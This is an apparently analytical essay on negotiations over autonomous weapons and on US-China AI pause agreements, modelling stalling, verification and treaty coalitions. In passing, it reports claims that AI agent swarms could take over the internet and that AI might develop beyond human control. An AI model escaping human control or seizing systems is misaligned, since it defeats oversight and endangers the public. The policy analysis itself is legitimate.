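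The drafting concern is serious because air defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles have to react faster than a person can, and a careless definition could outlaw them. But the experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons in September, with Russia's consent, so the case for defining the subject first was somewhat weaker by November. Drafters can also exempt particular systems during negotiations, and a government that refuses to begin until it knows the exemptions is reversing the usual order.

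The United States prefers to apply existing law through testing, legal reviews of weapons and procedures for their use. Like Russia and Israel, it has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Israel adds that a weapon's legality depends on how people use it and what part they play, not on autonomy alone. None of this explains why voluntary guidelines should take five years when, in 2021, the United States proposed two years for a code of conduct. One delegate told NPR that they were "just kicking the can down the road". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told The Guardian that governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

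Campaigners criticized the use of procedure most harshly. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the conference, Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus decision-making. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

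The evidence that Russia was stalling is fairly strong. It insisted on a demand that nobody else supported, it had apparently planned the dispute in advance, and it edited passages unrelated to its stated concerns about definitions and existing law. It had also used the question of observers to disrupt earlier meetings. Its objection to the EU may have been sincere, given the war in Ukraine, but that does not explain the edits. But Russia did not veto the final mandate, which a government that wanted no talks at all could have done.

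### What other governments gained from Russia's objections

Russia's tactics took up time, but they probably did not prevent a binding mandate. The United States and Israel also opposed one, and either could have blocked it. If Russia had not attended, the conference would most likely have adopted an agenda on Monday, reviewed the existing rules and had several more days to bargain over the new mandate. The mandate might then have included the verb "negotiate", but the conference would still have had to leave the legal status open or persuade the United States to change its mind.

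Other reluctant governments could therefore let Russia take the blame, much as oil exporters have benefited from Saudi objections in the climate talks. The diplomat who counted only one active opponent may have left out governments that agreed with Russia but stayed quiet. A European diplomat told The Guardian that governments lacked the political will to regulate these weapons as urgently as the problem required. Before the last night's talks, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Some countries have the power and others the majority." He also said that the delegates could not leave empty-handed, which suggests that his side had little it could threaten to do.

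The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties, shows what can happen when no party loses much by leaving without an agreement. Its review conference also works by consensus, and in May 2026 it failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada refused a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone objected, over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. After each failure the treaty's obligations stayed in force, so governments lost a statement of shared aims but no existing rule. The CCW had no rules on autonomous weapons to fall back on, and members that opposed a treaty still risked seeing the subject move to a forum without vetoes. Both sides therefore had more to lose in Geneva, which may be why they were still negotiating over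 the choice of a verb at four in the morning.

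## How the AI race changes what each side gains by waiting

The CCW's parties gave their experts until 2028 to write rules for autonomous weapons. Two more years of talks would postpone the benefits of an agreement. Because AI is advancing fast, the delay can also change which countries are ahead, and so which of them want an agreement at all. This matters most between the United States and China, which both had reasons in 2026 to expect better terms later.

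### The case for waiting

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes the leader's case for waiting in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Writing before President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, he estimated that China was eight months behind. He thought tighter controls on chip exports could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, and that China would then negotiate seriously because it feared American AI. A leader that agreed to a freeze now would also give up any commercial and military gains from pulling further ahead.

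An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) sets out the trailing country's case against a slowdown. China seems to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. Accepting a slowdown now would limit its progress just as its advantages were starting to show.

Both governments can sincerely expect waiting to strengthen their position relative to the other, but at most one can be right. Suppose a pact is worth 100 units to the two together. If A expects to get 70 by waiting a year and B expects 50, their expectations total 120, so no division today will satisfy both unless the delay itself would harm them enough to make up the difference.

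One drawback of waiting is the risk of catastrophe, which both sides bear. Suppose a pact is worth V to a country, another month of racing brings it g, and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe during that month is h. The country gets V by signing now and g + (1 − h)V by signing a month later, so it gains by waiting as long as h is below g/V.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a pact (V) | 100 | 80 |
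| Gain from another month of racing (g) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Monthly risk at which waiting stops paying | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| When the risk gets that high, if it starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 points a month | Month 10 | Month 20 |

In this invented example, the pact is worth less to the follower because the pact would lock in second place, and racing is worth more because the follower is catching up. The follower therefore holds out ten months longer than the leader. By month 20, there is a 25 per cent chance that the catastrophe has already happened.

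The leader can shorten the wait by offering the follower a concession in return for signing. In month 15, the follower would gain about 1.2 units by holding out until month 20, while the leader would lose about 3.3. A concession worth 2 units would therefore leave both better off. But the prospect of a concession gives the follower a reason to exaggerate how long it is willing to wait.

These thresholds depend on the risk that governments perceive, so a government that perceives none will never stop waiting. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover, saying "The whole thing is a hoax". If he meant it, a rising risk won't change his calculation until he believes it is real.

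### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even if both countries agree to pause, the chips they keep installing make it easier to cheat. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works out how long a pause could last as cheating gets easier.

In his model the follower is six months behind, and each country's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it pauses. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to pick up. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower catches up after

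ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9 and catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader must find out and respond before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. The time shrinks, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same, because a later programme starts with more chips.

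Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they catch a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in the race, with a payoff of 1. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

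which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause, so m can be at most 0.056. Together these conditions require a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9, and from then on the inspections that would deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
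|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Even at the minimum level of inspection needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. It complies only because the gamble is not worth taking. Cutting the success rate to 20 per cent on the first day would require an inspection rate of about 0.13, more than twice what either country would pay for.

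Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that being overtaken is decisive, although in his own simulation a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the most advanced systems first. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so the model shows when a pause could hold, not that governments would choose one. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, but the direction of the effect is much more reliable, because more chips do shorten the time needed to catch up.

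Once a pause has begun, a party that is behind in the AI race has a new way to stall. It can drag out talks about stricter inspections without breaking any promise, while its chances of cheating successfully improve every month. Negotiators could guard against this by agreeing to short terms and tightening the detection standard at each review. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which on Gan's figures would need much cheaper inspections or some other safeguard.

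### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a country does better by racing, whatever the other does, depends on how bad its government thinks it would be to lose control of superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium often say that each country does better by racing. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

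Their model has two countries that each choose once between racing and pausing. A country that pauses develops the technology safely but more slowly. A country that races is more likely to win, but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries C. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

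C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice and B measures how much speed a country gains by racing. With B at 1.5, the winner taking everything (W = 1) and two equal rivals (q = 0.5), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula shows that a country should pause even against a rival that races when C is above 8.9. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps some benefit (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

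Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose C is 3 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader does best to pause even if the follower races, but the follower races even if the leader pauses, because its threshold for pausing has risen to about 3.6. The follower's carelessness matters only if it wins, which is unlikely, and racing gives it the best chance of winning.

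This complicates McGuire's plan to widen the gap first and negotiate later. In Gan's model, a wider gap makes a pause easier to police. If export controls cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, catching up takes 13.5 months instead of 12. But a bigger lead may also give the leader a larger share of control if the two race, which would make the follower more tempted to cheat. If catching up still takes 12 months, raising the leader's share from 50 to 55 per cent moves the last month in which the pause can hold from 18.9 to 10.8. McGuire could reply that his plan relies on China being so afraid of American AI that it would accept limits in order to restrain it, and that neither model includes this fear.

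Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a game played once leaves out timing, so the model can't show how long a government should stall. It also assumes that both countries would suffer equally from a catastrophe and know how far apart they are. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win, so the result supports slower, safer development more than a permanent halt.

They also argue that governments take the danger more seriously than before, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. The later record is mixed. The New Delhi summit declaration did not mention AI safety, although China's internet regulator has warned that AI might develop beyond human control, according to Mint.

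### Promises nobody can check

Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor to make AI safety agreements checkable. The processor could report what a chip had been running or block forbidden work. In an appendix to *Part III* (2025) of their series on these "hardware-enabled guarantees", they ask when two countries would keep such an agreement.

Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning a race safely u, and losing it 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q the chance that the country that cheats first goes on to win. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

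u(1 − p)q < 1.

With u = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a country should comply unless it thinks cheating would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection leaves a cheat with only a small head start, which keeps q closer to a half. The inequality also implies that cheating never pays once p is above 1 − 1/u, which is one third here. (The report prints this threshold as 1/u, apparently by mistake.)

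The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 per cent, or if the follower offered terms that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader.

Aarne and Petrie point out that governments would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed, which makes racing more attractive than the model suggests. The hardware also has weaknesses. If the chips only report violations, both countries keep unrestricted computing power and could start racing overnight. If the chips enforce the rules, a country that finds a flaw in the chips can advance while its rivals are still bound.

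Offers and threats are much less effective when neither side can check what the other is doing. Suppose side A offers to hold back its AI development, which would be worth 10 units to side B, in return for concessions that would leave B 4 units worse off. If B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A would carry on in secret, the offer is worth only 3 units to B, so B refuses. A threat fails for the same reason. If A threatens to speed up unless B makes the concessions, but would probably speed up anyway, B gains far less than 10 units by giving in.

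McGuire thinks no agreement limiting Chinese AI could be verified. That may be too strong, but inspection can expose secrets, which can hurt a government much more than paying the inspectors' salaries. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. If the loss of secrecy doubled the burden on each country, a pause in his example could not start.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. McGuire reports that, before the first meeting, their governments were considering an AI safety dialogue. The only earlier one was in 2024. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He was on the American side of this dispute, but it is easy to believe that the diplomats made this complaint, since Chinese officials and companies have often made it in public.

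| Meeting | AI | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A safety dialogue under consideration beforehand | A Board of Trade to manage tariff cuts |
| Washington, September | A channel for reporting incidents, and a dialogue planned for November | Truce extended from 10 November to 10 January |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding on military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary | No agreement announced |
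| Miami, 14–15 December (planned) | Regulation reportedly on the agenda | Tariff cuts and the future of the truce |

Before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The governments were therefore still listing problems. On 10 November he said they should have no illusions about their differences on AI, HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports. A week later, the governments had still not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

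Xi and Trump talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi stressed building on recent progress and managing differences, while Trump said that as long as the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

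This goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted that they would never give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also doesn't define a major operation. For now, nobody can check whether either side is keeping the promise, and it would rule out little that either army is likely to be doing.

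### Trade deadlines and chip controls

Stalling the trade talks risks new tariffs and export controls, while the AI talks carry no comparable penalty for delay. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that if the truce lapses on 10 January, China's suspended controls on rare earths and an extra 24 per cent duty on American goods could return. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 January, and that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

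Short extensions of the trade truce leave both sides' threats in place and give the presidents a reason to keep meeting, which has helped the AI talks. But a government that is angry about tariffs can cancel an AI meeting and lose very little. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said he was exploring "a bigger deal" but did not rule out simply continuing the truce. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again (interview relayed by aif.ru in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

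On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China must now identify their users. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences for advanced chips. A Chinese spokesman called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understanding, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

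The available record does not show that the rule was a bargaining move, although its timing could suggest that Washington wanted leverage in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. But it also describes a department trying to show that it was acting, after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Bessent did not present the rule as something to trade away. After the summit, he said that the proper restrictions were in place and that Trump had taken "a very firm line" on which chips China could buy.

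The evidence for linkage in the other direction is better. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed the controls to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern for the wider relationship had been holding back chip policy.

Looser chip controls would be an obvious concession for the United States to offer China in exchange for an AI agreement, but they would also make the agreement harder to police. In one of Gan's variations, the follower relies less on diffusion and more on its own research, as it might with more computing power. When diffusion's share of its progress falls from 81 to 41 per cent, the last month in which a pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 2.5. Tariff cuts would be a safer concession, since they do much less to speed up Chinese AI, but it is unclear whether China would accept them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits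 back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricted China's computing power.

### The laboratories' call to slow down

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also argued for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, saying that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. According to The Brussels Times, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it.

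China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same newspaper, reported that Chinese experts saw the essay as an attempt to protect the American lead. In December Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

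The Chinese objection has some merit. If both countries slowed down equally while the United States kept China short of chips, the American lead would probably last longer. Trump raised nearly the opposite objection when he said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who wanted to stop it, possibly including China. Both objections can be right, because a slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while one that bound both countries might preserve the American lead. A proposal would have to address both, perhaps by easing some chip controls as inspections proved reliable. Amodei, who wants a shared slowdown and continued controls, is asking China to accept the disadvantages of both.

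China could fear an AI catastrophe and still reject an offer that looks one-sided, so rejecting one doesn't show indifference to the danger. Its minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. The laboratories' motives are just as hard to infer. Commercial interest could explain the terms Amodei proposed, because a slowdown confined to American companies would handicap them, while one that included China would protect their lead. But a company that sincerely feared losing control of AI might propose the same terms.

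The record also doesn't show that Washington set up the AI dialogue to stall. McGuire recommended talking while widening the US lead, but he no longer worked for the government. Trump has said openly that the United States will not slow down, and a government that wanted to stall would have more reason to sound willing to.

### Two years in Geneva

If computing power keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, the leading countries will have 16 times as much by the time the mandate ends for the experts writing the text on autonomous weapons. Amodei predicted in September that unless researchers slowed down, swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. That would be more than a year before the Geneva deadline.

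Gan also cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time between a system that automates the engineering work behind machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, so both milestones could fall within the two-year mandate if the first came early enough. The uncertainty is large, however. In each forecast, there is a one in ten chance that the gap will be much longer, more than 3.6 years in the fastest case and more than 15.5 in the slowest.

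These forecasts concern general AI research, and armies do not need superhuman AI scientists to build a drone that picks its own targets. Fast progress could still make rules about testing and human supervision out of date before anyone signs them. The experts' description of an autonomous weapon may still apply to new technology because it depends on what a system can do. Armies will also have bought more of these weapons by 2028, so a ban would require them to give up more.

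Believing that time is short may further weaken the treaty's supporters. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more impatient side gets the smaller share, and a government that expects the technology to advance faster than the talks has reason to accept a weak text soon. The military powers could become impatient too, if cheap autonomous weapons spread to their enemies or an accident frightened them. Until then, they lose little by using the full two years.

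## Voting, changing forum and other answers to blocking

The governments that would rather have no treaty on autonomous weapons lose little if the Geneva talks fail in 2028. To change that, the other governments have to take away the veto or make it less attractive to use. Suppose a reluctant state values having no treaty at 0, a weak text it helped to write at −1, and a strict treaty that others write without it at −3. It will block the weak text if doing so means there will be no treaty. If the others would then write the strict treaty elsewhere with probability p, blocking is worth −3p, so the state should accept the weak text once p is above one third. But a treaty it never joins may hurt it little. If the loss is only 0.5, the state should block even if the others are certain to go ahead.

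### Putting the text to a vote

In March 2013 a UN conference met for two weeks to finish a treaty regulating the conventional arms trade. The conference worked by consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. On 28 March the president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus. Five days later, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'*.

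The three states' veto therefore delayed the treaty's adoption by less than a week and brought no changes to the text, although others shared some of their complaints. Syria, for example, wanted a ban on arming unauthorized groups, and Cuba and Nicaragua also criticized the lack of one. Cuba, which abstained, said that some countries had agreed to "force" a decision. Nicaragua warned that adopting the treaty by vote would waste the chance of universal membership.

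Nicaragua's warning was partly right. China, Russia and India abstained, as MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013) reported. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

The vote worked partly because the earlier talks had used consensus. The United States had made consensus a condition of taking part, and when it asked for more time in July 2012, the first conference closed without a treaty. By 2013 Washington could support the text, and only three isolated governments were blocking it. An Assembly vote on autonomous weapons would be different, because in October 2026 the United States and Russia were among the five states that voted against even opening negotiations. The Assembly could adopt a treaty over their objections,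 but it couldn't make them join.

Voting is more effective against a last-minute demand. On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly met to adopt the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration with an annex on digital technology. Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, proposed an amendment saying that the UN "shall not intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of states (Ultes, 2024, *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action*). He said Russia would distance itself from the consensus if the amendment was not included (DW). The secretary-general had prepared three speeches because he did not know whether the Pact would pass (ABC News, *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*).

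The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Governments that liked the UN Charter's principle of non-interference probably found it easier to refuse to consider the amendment than to vote against its wording.

A late demand works when refusing it might leave everyone without a text. Refusing Russia's demand carried little risk, because Russia could at most have forced a vote on the Pact and lost that vote. TASS reported that Russia distanced itself from the Pact and its digital annex, but neither is binding, so both sides gave up little.

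### Calling a conference under Article 8

The CCW itself allows a majority of its parties to start negotiations. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol. The UN secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views and, if a majority agree, must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65 parties and recommends this route if the parties cannot agree on a mandate by consensus. It reports that, by August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

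The 66 supporters are only one more than the 65 needed. If each had a 95 per cent chance of confirming its support in writing, and no other party agreed, the chance of reaching 65 would be only about 15 per cent. With 70 supporters, the figure Human Rights Watch gave later, it would be 86 per cent. Other parties might well join, but some supporters might prefer not to oppose the United States in writing, especially now that the experts have a new mandate.

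The larger difficulty comes at the end of the conference, because protocols must be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention". GVOON (1984), an archive of East German law gazettes, reproduces this wording. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they can still veto the finished protocol. But supporters would by then have a negotiated text, and could take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the arms trade treaty did.

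Neither route would bind a state that stayed out, and a state that joined a CCW protocol could later withdraw. According to the University of Oslo's copy of the convention, withdrawal takes a year's notice, but a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the war is over.

### A majority for delay

Opponents of an agreement can also use votes to delay it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, spent years on rules that would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limit. In April 2025 its members approved a draft by 63 votes to 16. They met in October to adopt it but voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

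In the week before the meeting, the US government had said it was considering sanctions, higher port fees and closing its ports to the ships of countries that backed the rules. Saudi Arabia then moved the adjournment, although gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year* attributes the proposal to Singapore. China, India and Panama, which had voted for the draft in April, voted for the delay.

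Opponents could have defeated the rules with 36 of 106 votes, because adoption required two thirds, as ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* implies. But a government that had supported the draft could vote to adjourn without openly reversing itself. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some delegates said the adjournment vote was really a vote against adoption, while others blamed "outside pressures" rather than the text.

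A public vote exposes each supporter to punishment whether or not its vote changes the result. Suppose the rules are worth 10 units to a small country, the United States would punish a vote for them with a loss of 0.5 units, and the chance that the country's vote is decisive is 3 per cent. Voting for the rules then gains the country 0.3 units on average and loses it 0.5. If all the supporters reason this way, they can defeat rules they all want. But under a consensus rule, they can stay silent and leave the blocking state to explain its objection.

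Even a majority might not have settled the matter. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing, so supporters of the rules saw a risk of winning without enough authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*.

Delay also damaged the text itself, because its dates were fixed. Brazil's delegate said postponing the text amounted to rejecting it. According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, the IMO put off the decision again in December 2026, this time to 2027. The rules could therefore take effect no earlier than 2029, two years late. Afterwards, Tuvalu's transport minister raised the possibility of turning to other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice.

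The United States could apply similar pressure in a vote on AI, since many governments depend on American chips and cloud services. Majority voting protects a text much better from an isolated objector than from a powerful one.

### Treaties written elsewhere

States have twice gone outside the CCW, where any state can block a decision, to write a treaty. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and pulled out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, after the CCW failed to agree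 on a negotiating mandate in 2006. That process produced a ban in 2008.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty, but their behaviour still changed somewhat. Exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, the number of countries producing them fell from about fifty to about a dozen, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The mine ban was not the only cause, because wars also ended and clearance teams removed old mines. But American restraint, in particular, is hard to explain without the stigma the ban created.

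The war in Ukraine has severely tested that restraint. Russia has used both kinds of weapon on a large scale, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which is not a member. The bans seem to have influenced outsiders mainly when those outsiders had little military need for the weapons.

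Leaving also changes the bargaining in the old forum. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states opposed it, many of them members of the 2008 treaty who feared that a weaker text would legitimize newer munitions. This time the blocking states were mainly supporters of a ban. They still had the 2008 treaty, but the countries with most of the world's cluster munitions were left with no limit on them.

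Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended a similar departure for autonomous weapons. It criticised the CCW because its parties have no common purpose, decide by consensus and have no deadlines, and because the forum's inclusiveness is under threat. The main argument for staying is that opponents may slowly change their views if they keep hearing from supporters, which wouldn't happen if the supporters met alone. The US accepted the word "control" in September 2026, which is a small piece of evidence for this argument.

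Stigma would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines. A mine that injures a farmer is evidence that somebody laid it, but investigators often can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the strike. A ban negotiated in another forum could still influence governments that want to be seen to obey the law, and it could stop companies in member states from supplying parts. Russia, which is fighting a war with drones, would have little reason to change its conduct.

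Talks on a treaty against plastic pollution show how hard it can be to decide to leave a forum. About a hundred countries wanted limits on plastic production, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers wanted a treaty about waste. The talks missed their deadline at the end of 2024 and failed again in Geneva in August 2025. The majority agreed to keep talking in the same forum rather than force a vote, whose legality was in dispute, or announce its own treaty.

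One likely reason is that the majority didn't control enough of what it wanted to limit. A country that gives up its landmines makes its own fields safer, regardless of who else joins. But if a hundred countries limit plastic production, factories elsewhere can make more plastic and sell it to them, unless the hundred also restrict trade in it.

### Why a small club may achieve little

No court can make a state stay in a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties would last if every country was free to leave. In a stable treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

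In a simple version with 20 identical countries, each country that exercises restraint gives up 10 units and provides a benefit of 4 to every country, including itself. No country will act alone, since it would give up 10 to gain 4. If three act together, each gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one of them leaves, the other two would get 2 × 4 − 10 = −2 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left loses its 2. A treaty among three is therefore stable. A treaty among four is not, because if one member left, the other three would carry on, and the one that left would save 10 and lose only 4.

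In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number at which restraint is worthwhile. This is c/b rounded up, where c is the cost of restraint.

| Benefit to each country from one country's restraint (b) | Stable members | Total gain from the stable treaty | Total gain if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 210 | 1,400 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 170 | 680 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 96 | 160 |

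The treaty attracts the fewest members when restraint would do the most good, because outsiders then benefit so much from a few members' efforts that they prefer not to join.

AI differs from this model because countries are far from identical. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN scientific panel's first report. A treaty between those two countries alone would cover about nine tenths of that power, compared with about a tenth for a treaty among all the others. The small membership in Barrett's model would therefore be much less of a problem for limits on the most advanced AI, as long as the members were the United States and China.

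Governments have formed clubs on either side of that divide. At the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. China is building its own organization. Neither club includes both the United States and China, the countries whose restraint matters most, and neither exists to limit AI.

A small group can grow if membership brings something that outsiders can't have. In the example with b = 4, each newcomer gives up 10 to gain 4, so a private benefit worth more than 6 would persuade every country to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Barrett thought these restrictions were a large part of the reason every country eventually joined.

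Advanced chips could play the same part in an AI agreement, because the United States and a few allies control most of the supply chain. They could sell freely only to countries that accept inspections, which might bring in many middle-sized countries. China would be harder to bring in, since more chips would also make cheating easier.

### Clauses that discourage waiting

A country may want a treaty but fear being bound while its rival stays free. Suppose having no treaty is worth 0 to the country, and joining is worth 5 if the rival also joins and −4 if it doesn't. The country should then join only if it thinks the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to join. If the treaty takes effect only after both have ratified it, joining can't leave the country worse off, so it no longer needs to estimate how likely the rival is to join.

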